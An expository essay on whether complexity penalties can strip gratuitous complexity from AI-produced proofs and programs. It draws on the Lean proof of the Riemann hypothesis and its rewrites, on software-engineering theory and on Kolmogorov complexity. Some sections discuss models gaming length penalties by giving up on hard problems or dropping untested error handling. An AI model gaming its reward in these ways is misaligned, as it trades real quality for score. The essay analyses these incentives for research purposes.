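# Can a simplicity penalty separate necessary from gratuitous complexity in model outputs?

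## Essential and accidental complexity, and why strong models raise the question

A simplicity penalty is a term in a training reward, or in a rule for choosing among outputs, that lowers an output's score as its measured complexity rises. It is one possible remedy for the proofs, programs and arguments that strong AI models now commonly produce, which work but which people can hardly follow. Some of the difficulty may be inherent in the task, and some may be padding or convolution that an editor could remove without loss. Whether a penalty can remove only the unnecessary difficulty depends on whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart.

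The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in number theory. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He published it without a paper, as code in Lean, a language that allows a small program, called a kernel, to check every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, reports that the proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein ran his own checks on it and found no errors. Within a day of the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

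Volunteers first tried deleting unnecessary code from the 17 million lines. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that an automated pass to remove code the final theorem never used could cut at most about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Little of the code was obviously unused. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other. Figures collected by Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, show that community trimming had removed about a fifth of the code by 26 November.

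Rewriting the proof removed far more lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines (a compact edition) or 300,000 (a readable one). Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. More than 99 per cent of the original lines were therefore unnecessary for proving the same theorems. Alpöge had already guessed that "most is unnecessary in the end", in a post quoted in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and he described himself as having been "yoloing a lot in there". The original proof's length may therefore be partly due to a hurried search by a person and a model together, and not just to the model's habits.

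Nobody has shown that the surviving lines are all needed. In the two days after the readable edition replaced the original, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes. By Dehaye's count, the total stayed near 480,000 lines (including comments and blanks), and the number of declarations behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5 per cent. He reads this as a "local minimum", a point from which no small change helps although a larger one might. Two days is a short trial, and Dehaye had a stake in the result, since he had been working on his own approach, which he expected to be much shorter. But what happened earlier that week supports his reading, because deletion tools had made the original look almost incompressible, and days later it shrank about two-hundredfold.

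### Brooks's distinction and the dispute over it

Programmers have had words for this distinction since the 1980s. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) asked why software stayed so hard to build while hardware improved so fast. He divided the difficulties into essence and accidents, terms he took from Aristotle. Essential difficulties are inherent in the nature of software. Accidental difficulties, which are not necessarily mishaps, come with how software is produced today but are not inherent in it. For Brooks, the essence of a program is a construct of interlocking concepts (data, relationships among data, algorithms) that stays the same however one writes it down.

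His clearest example is the move from machine code to high-level languages. A program in machine code is written in terms of bits, registers and branches, none of which were part of the programmer's original idea. A high-level language supplies the operations and data types the programmer had in mind, which removes a layer of complexity from the text without changing what the program does. Brooks wrote that most observers credited that step with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he did not expect many more like it. Removing all the remaining accidental complexity could make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort, and he doubted that it did.

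Essential complexity in Brooks's sense need not be deep or interesting. A program has to fit the interfaces of other systems, and these differ only because different people designed them. Brooks called the resulting complexity arbitrary, but he still classed it as essential because no redesign of the program alone can remove it.

Brooks was writing mostly about the labour of building software, but his distinction can also be applied to the finished output. Gratuitous complexity is the part of an output's complexity that an editor could remove without lowering the output's quality. Necessary complexity is the least complexity that an output of the same quality can have, under a stated measure. The distinction extends easily from programs to proofs. Letovsky (2026) points out in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that logicians have long known of a deep correspondence between the two,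 and that Lean itself can be regarded as a programming language.

In *Out of the Tar Pit*, Moseley and Marks (2006) accepted Brooks's distinction but denied that most of the complexity left in contemporary systems was essential. They counted complexity as essential only if it is inherent in the problem "as seen by the users". Everything else is accidental in their view, including complexity that comes from performance issues and from "suboptimal language and infrastructure". They considered the main cause to be state, meaning the stored values that a program changes as it runs, because of which the same instruction can have different effects at different times. They also outlined a way of building systems that minimizes state.

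The two positions differ partly over how much of a typical system is accidental, which nobody had measured. They also differ over what to treat as fixed. If a neighbouring system's interface has a quirk that no user has heard of, Brooks counts the code that copes with it as essential, because the program would fail without it. On the users' test the same code looks accidental, because in an ideal world the quirk would not exist. A cache, which stores earlier answers so that a program need not compute them again, raises a similar problem. No user asks for a cache, and Moseley and Marks would class it as accidental, yet the program may be too slow to use without it.

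The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jay reports that only 6.6 per cent of the original code belonged to the final argument. The rest built tools for it, many of them established mathematical theories that Lean's library lacked. The proof would have been shorter with a fuller library. Whether that material counts as necessary depends on whether one takes the library as given.

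Much of this disagreement goes away once someone specifies what counts as quality and what the output may take for granted. The cache, for example, is necessary only if the program has to be fast. A harder objection comes from Dan Luu, who argues in *Against essential and accidental complexity* that Brooks could not have known how much accidental complexity was left, because a correct bound would require him to foresee what programmers would do with tools that did not yet exist. Similarly, any estimate of how much of a single output is gratuitous depends on the best rewriting tools of the day. For the Riemann proof, that estimate went from 8 per cent to over 99 per cent within a week. There is also no agreed scale for such estimates. *Reasoning about Complexity*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, defines accidental complexity as whatever complexity is in the solution but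 not in the problem, and concedes that no good measure of it exists yet.

### Why the line matters for model outputs

People have always relied on expert work they could not have done themselves, but they could usually assume that the expert understood it and could answer questions about it. With a strong model there may be no such person, and whoever must decide whether to trust the output has little to go on except the output itself and any tests it has passed.

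The kernel settles whether the theorem in a Lean proof holds, so reading the proof serves other purposes. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says that the machine checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) suggests what such an explanation would be worth when he discusses the 372 papers of machine-found results that OpenAI released in October 2026. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them, they could do all sorts of new things with those ideas, some of practical value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something people can, among other things, share, follow and learn from. Anyone who accepts the kernel's verdict as proof enough must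 reject that definition, but can still agree that an unreadable proof has lost much of its use.

Most model outputs have no proof-checking kernel to verify them. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole, and an argument about policy may have no test. Protection then depends largely on someone reading the output, and each pointless step takes attention from steps that might contain an error. In 1986, Brooks traced security trapdoors in software to program states that nobody had pictured because the program's structure was too complex. A reader who cannot tell padding from substance may reject sound work because it is hard, or accept bad work because its obscurity looks like depth.

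When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a clear solution and a convoluted one earn the same score, and there is evidence that such training can make solutions harder to read. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, but there are smaller ones, including a machine-written proof of a single olympiad problem that ran to 4,357 lines. A simplicity penalty would give the clear solution a higher score, but it would also penalise every other feature that adds to the measured complexity, including those the task needs.

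### Four test outputs

It helps to try a proposed measure on small cases where the right answer seems obvious before trusting it with 17 million lines. Suppose a model produces each of the following.

1. A padded proof. It is correct, but some of its steps do no work: it establishes lemmas that it never uses and treats cases that other cases already cover.
2. The shortest program for some task. It runs correctly and no shorter program would do, but nobody can read it.
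3. An endgame table, which gives perfect play for every position in a chess endgame with a few pieces on the board. A short program generates the table from the rules of chess, after a vast amount of computation.
4. A table of constants. It lists a great many measured values, such as properties of materials, which follow no known pattern and which the task requires.

Most people would readily call the extra steps in the padded proof gratuitous. They would call the table of constants necessary, however long it is, because the task needs every entry. The endgame table also seems necessary, at least for a player who must move before the computation could finish, even though everything in it follows from the rules.

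The shortest program is harder to classify, because nothing in it can be deleted, yet a reader would gladly exchange it for a longer version with sensible names and separate parts. Its difficulty therefore looks gratuitous, although its length does not. An argument might overturn any of these verdicts, but anyone who proposes a measure that treats the unreadable program as ideal, or the constants as waste because there are so many of them, should explain why.

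### Three meanings of "simple"

Part of the trouble is that people who call an output simple may mean that it is short, took little work to find, or is easy to follow. The four outputs score quite differently on these three measures.

| Output | Length | Work to find it | Difficulty for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded proof | Longer than it need be | That of the proof inside it, and little more | Moderate: the reader must work out which steps matter |
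| Shortest program | As short as possible | Very great | Extreme |
| Endgame table | Very long | Vast computation | Easy to look up a move, hard to see why it is best |
| Table of constants | Long | Much measurement, little computation | Low |

The Riemann proof shows the same separation in real work. Alpöge and Claude spent months of expert-guided effort finding the argument, according to a Quanta Magazine account that Torres summarises. A rewrite then cut the text by a factor of two hundred in days. Readers cannot tell from the shorter text how much work the search took. Making the proof short was also different from making it easy to read. Sernau and his colleagues wrote one edition to be as short as they could make it and another for people to read, and the second has about four times as much code, not counting documentation. Dehaye, who knows the related mathematics, judged the new proof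 much shorter but still not elegant.

Difficulty for a reader is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who is reading. Letovsky studied it by analysing what programmers said aloud while they worked on unfamiliar code, so his evidence is about people as much as programs. When Moseley and Marks complained of complexity, they also meant how hard a system is to understand, and they ranked the volume of code as a lesser cause than state. Explaining a long proof also takes separate work. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann argument, written with the help of three AI models, is 265 pages long in its second draft. It covers only the original hypothesis, not its generalisation, and still rests on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

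A penalty has to act on something a computer can count during training, such as lines or tokens. But people usually want to reduce difficulty, and nobody has a way to measure that.

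## What a penalty on complexity removes, and when it costs quality

Suppose that someone has settled on a measure of complexity, such as length in tokens, and a measure of quality, such as the share of tests a program passes. Write C(y) for the complexity of an output y and q(y) for its quality. For a given task, C*(q) is the lowest complexity of any output whose quality is at least q:

C*(q) = min { C(y) : q(y) ≥ q }

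The necessary complexity at quality q is C*(q), and the gratuitous complexity of an output y is C(y) − C*(q(y)). C*(q) never falls as q rises, because any output that meets a higher standard also meets a lower one.

A recent case from mathematics shows how much depends on the choice of q. The Komlós conjecture states that, for any list of vectors of length at most one, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each vector so that no coordinate of the sum exceeds a fixed bound, however many vectors there are. In September 2026 an AI research agent run by Guo, Fang and Lu found a proof with a bound of about 7.5 (a smaller bound makes a stronger theorem). Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, calls that proof quite technical and reports that much of its heavy machinery is unnecessary if a larger bound is acceptable. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *An elementary proof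 of the Komlós conjecture*, use only basic calculus and elementary probability, but their bound is 36.

The machinery is therefore gratuitous for a reader who only wants to know that some bound exists, but the elementary proof does not show that it is gratuitous for a reader who needs 7.5. Simplicity may weaken the bound less than these two numbers suggest, since Karingula and Lovett did not try to optimise theirs. Within weeks, *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) gave a short proof with a bound of 3π, about 9.4. Each new proof lowers the known upper bound on C*(q), but none shows how much lower C*(q) could be.

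### Additive and constrained penalties

An additive penalty picks the output with the highest value of q(y) − λC(y), where the positive number λ sets how much each unit of complexity lowers the score. The idea is old in genetic programming, a method that breeds programs by random variation and selection. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) credits it to John Koza, who subtracted a constant times a program's size from its fitness, and stresses the importance of choosing the right constant.

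A constrained penalty instead sets a minimum quality and selects the least complex output that reaches it. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) formulates this for language models as finding the smallest length budget that keeps performance on a dataset above a threshold. During training, the method adjusts the weight on the threshold according to whether the model meets it, so nobody has to guess a fixed λ.

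Five imaginary outputs for the same task show how the two forms differ.

| Output | Quality | Complexity | C*(q) at that quality | Gratuitous part | Score at λ = 0.0001 | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 400 | 150 | 250 | 0.860 | 0.500 | −0.300 |
| B | 0.90 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0.885 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| C | 0.80 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
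| D | 0.95 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.350 | −0.850 |
| E | 0.92 | 450 | 450 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.470 | −0.430 |

A and B are equally good, but B is simpler by 250 units, so B scores 250λ higher and beats A at every positive λ. Choosing B over A removes only gratuitous complexity. Any output with a simpler alternative of at least equal quality loses in the same way, so the output that an additive penalty picks from a complete list has no gratuitous complexity.

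The penalty also acts on necessary complexity. D is the most complex output in the table, but it needs all of that complexity to reach its quality. It has 0.05 more quality than B and 450 more units of complexity, so it scores highest only while λ is below 0.05/450, or about 0.00011. B then scores highest until λ reaches 0.10/50, or 0.002, above which C does. Both switches reduce quality along with complexity, but in the scores they look just like the switch from A to B, which left quality unchanged.

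No other output is both better and simpler than E, since only D is better and D is more complex. But E never gets the highest score under an additive penalty, because it outscores D only if λ is above 0.0002 and outscores B only if λ is below about 0.00007. On a graph of quality against complexity, E lies below the straight line from B to D. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for weighing several objectives at once, gives the general rule that a weighted sum can miss such points when the options are discrete. Such points need not be rare. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* shows that the curve of a function related to C*(q) can take a wide class of shapes. That function gives the least complexity of any set of similar objects that contains a given object and stays within a given size.

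The constrained form can reach all four outputs that have no gratuitous part. Thresholds of 0.80, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 yield C, B, E and D, respectively. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of engineering design, states the theorem behind this, that if no rival improves on an option in one respect without being worse in another, some bound makes that option a solution, and the option's own value will serve as the bound. Setting the threshold at the current output's quality replaces A with B and leaves D alone, whereas an additive penalty with λ = 0.001 would replace both with B. In this sense, the constrained form separates necessary from gratuitous complexity by definition.

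Missing E matters less if only averages count. A model that answers two questions in five at D's level and the rest at B's has an average quality of 0.92 and an average complexity of 330, well under E's 450. But missing E still matters to someone who has to read one particular proof, because that proof will be at either B's level or D's.

Genetic programming also has a more cautious rule, lexicographic parsimony pressure, which uses size only to break ties between equally good programs (*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, 2018). Applied to the table, it picks D. The rule is the constrained form with the threshold set at the best available quality.

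All of this assumes that q measures everything people care about, and that someone can find an output as simple as C*(q) allows.

### Tests that miss part of the quality

Suppose A's extra 250 units include the code that handles a full disk, and no test fills the disk. A is the better program, but it ties with B on measured quality, so B wins under both forms of penalty.

Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured how often automatic trimming tools make this kind of mistake. They cut eleven real programs, including the web server nginx, down by hand to a single use each, keeping the error handling that the use required. Then they ran the tools on the same programs. Two of the tools delete code and keep the deletion if the tests still pass. On average, these removed more than 70 per cent of the lines that the hand-made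 versions had kept, and in the worst case 94 per cent. The losses included error messages for failed system calls and the locks that stop parallel threads from corrupting shared data. One tool removed a safety check from rm, the Unix command that deletes files, and when it tested the result, the damaged program deleted a system directory in its environment.

Better tests would catch some of these errors, but Bilal and colleagues argue that they would not catch all of them. For example, a test suite that varies only user input will not trigger a disk failure. By contrast, tools that analysed the code without running it removed almost nothing that the program needed, but they kept on average 77 per cent of the functions they could have dropped.

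Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a similar gap where an exact answer was available. That paper studied how many of its inputs a fixed system needs, so the parallel with outputs is only an analogy. A classifier of handwritten digits read each image as sixteen blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but it needed fifteen to do so on every possible image, so four blocks that looked removable on the test data were necessary. Simas also proved that checking a single deletion against every possible input is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist. One counterexample is enough to refute a deletion, but confirming that a deletion is safe takes an exhaustive check or some insight into how the system works.

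A complexity penalty gives a model an extra incentive to cut whatever the tests don't check. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes but is rewarded for only some of them. If the optimisation converges, it drives the unrewarded attributes to their minimum. Similarly, a model can include untested error handling at no loss of reward until a complexity penalty is added, after which each such line lowers the reward with no offsetting gain.

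### One price for easy and hard tasks

Training covers many tasks, and C*(q) differs from task to task. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the consequence for an additive length penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a blank answer earns 0, and the penalty subtracts λ per token. If the shortest correct solution to a question takes L tokens, the best score for solving it is 1 − λL, which beats leaving it blank only if λ is less than 1/L.

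A standard model solves the equation 8x + 9 = 23 in about 50 tokens, while a reasoning model may use over 1,000. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of λ per token. If the training set also includes a problem that needs at least 10,000 tokens, λ must stay below 0.0001 for a correct solution to that problem to earn a positive reward. At that level, 950 tokens of padding on the equation lose the model less than a tenth of the reward. Raising λ to 0.0005 increases that loss to nearly half, but a perfect solution to the hard problem then scores −4 at best, and the model does better by giving up. Models do learn to give up. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a run in which wrong answers were not penalized, however short they were, and both answer length and accuracy collapsed within 100 training steps.

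Feng and colleagues respond by tying the penalty to the model's success rate, so that it nearly vanishes on questions the model seldom solves. This assumes that hard questions need long answers. If a question is hard because it needs one clever step, a padded answer would mostly escape the penalty. Another option is to multiply by a length term instead of subtracting one. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) scores efficiency as accuracy times the square root of 1 − L/Lmax, where L is here the length of the response and Lmax is a ceiling for the dataset. Under this score, a correct answer below the ceiling always beats a blank one, though a long enough answer still scores very low.

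The constrained form has the same problem if its threshold applies to average accuracy. The least complex way to stay above 90 per cent may be to give up on the hardest tenth of the questions, which often need the longest answers.

### Simple outputs that the model does not find

A penalty can only choose among outputs that the model produces. Suppose the model never produces B. At λ = 0.001, the additive penalty then picks C instead of B, and quality drops from 0.90 to 0.80. A constrained penalty with a quality threshold of 0.90 picks A, which meets the threshold but includes 250 gratuitous units. Those units appear necessary because the model produced no simpler output that is as good.

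Rowan (2026), in *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo on T^3*, describes such a case in detail. The theorem is about a randomly stirred conducting fluid in which a magnetic field grows exponentially, at a rate that does not fade as the fluid's electrical resistance shrinks. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the central idea almost without help, but its proof ran an induction backwards in time, which Rowan calls "needlessly confusing". He suggested a forward argument, and after further rounds of revision the model produced a somewhat better manuscript that still made a simple idea hard to understand. He eventually rewrote the proof from scratch, with a simpler set of flows.

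*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes a milder case. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol gave three-dimensional examples where two dimensions were enough, and a proof that relied on a "mysterious potential function". The human authors noticed a connection to a neighbouring field and used it to replace the proof with a shorter one.

Rowan thinks current models are "lazy" because they stop once a strategy works and do not try to simplify it unless someone prods them. If laziness is the only problem, a penalty could help by giving them a reason to simplify. But in his case the model still fell short after he gave it the simpler argument, so lack of incentive cannot explain everything.

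### Penalising during training or rewriting afterwards

When developers apply the penalty while a model is learning, rather than to choose among finished outputs, it also changes which outputs the model will produce next. This can do harm that the table does not show. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a genetic programming problem in which preferring smaller programs, even just to break ties, harms the search. Breaking ties this way never lowers quality when someone compares two finished programs, but here it interferes with random drift in program size that helps the search. The harm depends on the task. On a different toy problem, the same rule reliably leads to the smallest optimal program.

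Language models show signs of something similar. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) found that a larger λ lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. In the worked example, λ only selects a point on the curve, but in training it apparently also affects how good a curve the model reaches. The paper's alternative leaves length out of the reward. The model answers each question several times, and training gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct answer. This is close to the constrained form, with correctness as the threshold.

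Rewriting starts from an output whose quality someone has already checked. That quality can serve as the threshold, and any rewrite that falls below it can be discarded in favor of the original, so measured quality need never fall. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), a paper in learning theory, describes this process for a correct but long proof that a person had found. Its authors reduced the proof to a short list of hints, gave the hints to GPT-5.5 Pro with the problem statement, and then kept removing hints to see whether the model could still recover the main steps. One of the alternative arguments they explored led to the much shorter published proof. The elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture also came from rewriting. Karingula and Lovett set out to understand the agent's argument, and used ChatGPT-6 Astra to simplify their own version over many rounds.

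Rewriting takes fresh work for every output, and it doesn't change the model's habits unless developers train on the results. It can also get stuck, as it did for the volunteers trimming the Riemann proof when small deletions stopped helping. It is only as safe as the check that compares the new version with the old. A proof kernel will reject a rewrite that drops a needed step, but a program that no longer handles a full disk will still pass a test suite that never fills the disk.

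## Kolmogorov complexity: the shortest description, and why necessity cannot be certified

The definition of C*(q) works with any measure of complexity, and the examples so far have used length in tokens or lines. Length is a crude measure because the same content can be written at very different lengths. The usual formal alternative is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

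Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, likens K to the size of a compressed file. The main difference is that the theory fixes only the decompressor. Any program that prints x counts as a description of x, even if nobody has a method for finding that program or it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Shen gives the example of sending x to a friend who already has a similar string y, which takes only a few bits. If x is a model's output, y would be the task, such as the statement of a theorem.

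Both definitions depend on a choice of programming language. Suppose that v is an interpreter for language V, written in language U. Anyone can turn a V program into a U program by putting v in front of it, so for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

where |v| is the interpreter's length in bits. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The two measures therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem.

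For an output as long as the first Riemann proof, such a constant would make no noticeable difference. For short outputs, it can be larger than the complexity itself. A function of twenty lines holds around 6,000 bits of text, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that, so which of two such functions is simpler may depend on the language chosen. The theory gives no reason to prefer either answer. Shen sets as an exercise a language in which every string has an even complexity, and the invariance theorem still holds for it.

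### The exhaustive-search argument

Suppose, then, that we measure complexity by K given the task, so that C*(q) is the lowest such K of any output that is good enough. This leads to a strange result for proofs in any fixed formal system where a program can check whether a string of symbols is a proof of a given statement T.

1. Write a program that takes T as input and generates every string of symbols, shortest first, in alphabetical order within each length.
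2. Have it run the checker on each string, then print the first valid proof of T and halt.
3. If T is a theorem, the search must succeed, and the string it prints is a shortest proof of T.
4. The program consists of a string generator and a proof checker. Its length, say c bits, depends on the formal system but not on T or on how long the proof is.
5. Hence K(proof|T) ≤ c for the first shortest proof of any theorem whatever.

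If quality means proving T, then C*(q) is at most c for every theorem T. By this measure, the necessary complexity of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at most a constant greater than that of a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

Nobody could run this search, because even a 1,000-bit proof might require checking more than 10^300 strings. But running time has no effect on K. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (Krajíček, 2021) uses a variant that counts running time, and shows that the complexity of a proof given the formula is then at most the length of any algorithm that finds it plus the logarithm of the algorithm's running time. For K, which ignores time, the bound is just the length of the algorithm.

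Any proof other than the first shortest one takes extra bits to specify. Suppose a proof uses 100 lemmas, none of which depends on another, so the writer can put them in any order. There are 100! possible orders, and for most of them it takes about 525 bits to specify which one the writer chose. Those bits raise the conditional complexity K(proof|T), although the choice is arbitrary and tells a reader nothing of interest. K(proof|T) also ignores how hard a proof was to find, so an idea that mathematicians spent a century looking for adds nothing if it belongs to the first shortest proof.

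The same thing happens outside mathematics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure both have short descriptions, and deterministic computation cannot raise K by much more than the length of the program that runs it. Judged by K, AlphaZero would seem to have learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues reject that conclusion as plainly wrong.

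For the same reason, regular padding barely raises K. Shen proves that for any computable operation f there is a constant c such that K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c. Writing every step of a proof ten times is a computable operation, and so is deleting the repeats. The padded proof is therefore ten times as long, but its Kolmogorov complexity differs from the original's by at most a constant. A model trained with a penalty on K would have hardly any incentive to avoid such repetition, or to avoid writing out a thousand similar cases that a short loop could generate.

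### Verdicts on the four test outputs

One could detect the repetition by comparing an output's length with its own K, rather than comparing K between outputs, and calling the excess length gratuitous. Nine-tenths of the proof repeated ten times would then count as excess. The table applies both methods to the four test outputs.

| Output | Ordinary verdict | K of the output | Length in excess of K |
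|---|---|---|---|
| Padded proof | The extra steps are gratuitous | Low, apart from arbitrary choices | Nearly the whole proof, including the steps that matter |
| Shortest program | Gratuitously hard to read | About its full length | Almost none |
| Endgame table | Necessary for a player short of time | Low | Nearly the whole table |
| Table of constants | Necessary | High | Little, if the digits are stored compactly |

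With the padded proof, K rises when the model adds an irrelevant lemma chosen from many possible ones. It hardly rises when the model adds cases that follow mechanically from others. Measuring how far the proof's length exceeds K catches both kinds of padding, but it also counts most of the good proof inside as excess, since a short program could have produced that proof by exhaustive search.

The shortest program gets a perfect result. If it had a description much shorter than itself, that description plus a fixed instruction to unpack and run it would be a shorter program for the same task. Its length is therefore within a constant of its K. A version with sensible names and separate parts is longer and cannot have a noticeably lower K, so the shortest program is the ideal under both methods, even though nobody can read it.

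A short program generates the endgame table, so the table's K is low, and counting the excess classifies almost all of it as gratuitous, even for a player short of time. The table of constants is the only case where both methods agree with ordinary judgment, and they do so only if the values really have no pattern. In the test case, the values follow no *known* pattern, which doesn't rule out an undiscovered one.

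### Uncomputability and Chaitin's theorem

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The proof resembles the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words. Suppose someone had a program for computing K. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print that string. If this longer program were 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description of a million bits or fewer. A larger program for K would not avoid the contradiction, because raising the target from a million to any number m adds only about log m bits.

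Shen proves the stronger result that if an algorithm never overestimates K, its answers never exceed some fixed number, whatever the string.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin applied the same reasoning to proof. Given a formal theory whose theorems are all true, one can write a program that lists the theorems, stops at the first one of the form "K(x) > n" in which n is larger than the program's own length, and prints x. If the program ever stopped, it would have printed x using fewer than n bits, which contradicts the theorem. So the theory contains no such theorem. For every theory of this kind, there is a constant c such that the theory does not prove K(x) > c for any particular x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

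Shen roughly estimates that, for standard theories and natural choices of language, the constant is at most 100,000 bits, or a few pages of text. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000 bits, but standard set theory cannot prove it. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable constant from the theory, but that no algorithm can always supply a string whose complexity exceeds it.

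The theorem also limits what anyone can prove about C*(q). To certify that a task needs high complexity, one would have to prove that every output of sufficient quality has K above some large n. If the theory could also prove that a particular output x was good enough, it would have proved K(x) > n, which is impossible once n exceeds c. If the table of constants is long, for example, nobody can prove that no short formula generates the measured values, however confident everyone may be. The theorem may not apply to outputs shorter than a few pages, but for those the choice of language can change K by a large fraction.

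Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest proof can in principle be found by trying every string shorter than a known proof, provided the checker always finishes, as in step 2 of the search argument. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, which is too many to try. This method doesn't work for programs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

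### Adding a time limit

K is uncomputable because a candidate program may run forever. The time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is some fixed polynomial in the length of x. A computer can find it by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps each, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so a practical measure would need a much faster method.

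The existence of such a method depends on whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except very rarely. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible exactly if such functions exist. Most cryptographers believe that they do, but nobody has proved it. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. "Mildly" means that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least some small fraction of strings, which could be 1/n² for strings of length n, or one in a million when n is 1,000.

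Liu and Pass use the hardness of computing K^t to construct a one-way function. The function takes a number ℓ and a long string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the program's output. Inverting it on ℓ and x means finding a program of length ℓ that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could compute K^t(x) by trying each ℓ in turn and taking the smallest that worked. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert.

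The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. Its output has low time-bounded complexity, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to reproduce it. Nearly all truly random strings have high complexity, so an efficient algorithm for K^t would tell the two apart, and the generator would not be secure. This argument was already known, but Liu and Pass also had to deal with algorithms that make occasional mistakes, which might fall on exactly the rare strings that a generator produces. They solved this with a generator whose outputs are spread too widely for the mistakes to cover them.

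Estimating complexity instead of computing it exactly does not help much. One can always guess that a string's complexity is its full length, and for random strings of 1,000 bits that guess is within about 20 bits of the true value in all but roughly one case in a million. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that did even slightly better could break one-way functions.

That result concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, which look nothing like proofs or programs. Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam extended it to strings from any source that an efficient program can sample, showing that one-way functions exist if and only if, for some such source, good approximations of ordinary K are hard to find on average. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) combines their approach with an earlier result on compression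 to cover finding short descriptions as well as measuring them. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if there is such a source for which every efficient compressor, at almost every string length, fails more than one time in a hundred to come close to the shortest description.

The source in Zimand's proof produces a random string half the time and the output of a pseudorandom generator the other half. The generator's seed needs to be no longer than the cube root of the string's length. A million-bit string might therefore be described by a 100-bit seed and the generator's code, even though no efficient test could distinguish it from random noise. Zimand designed this source to defeat compressors, and nothing suggests that models write proofs in this way. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every source, but leaves open how well a method could do on the outputs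 that models produce.

A time limit also makes complexity less definite. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring how much information an infinite sequence contains per bit. The first is based on how far a program can compress the start of the sequence, and the second on how well a gambler can do by betting on each bit in turn. Without a time limit, the two measures agree on every sequence. If one-way functions exist, they differ for some sequences under a polynomial time limit, and the gap can be almost as large as possible.

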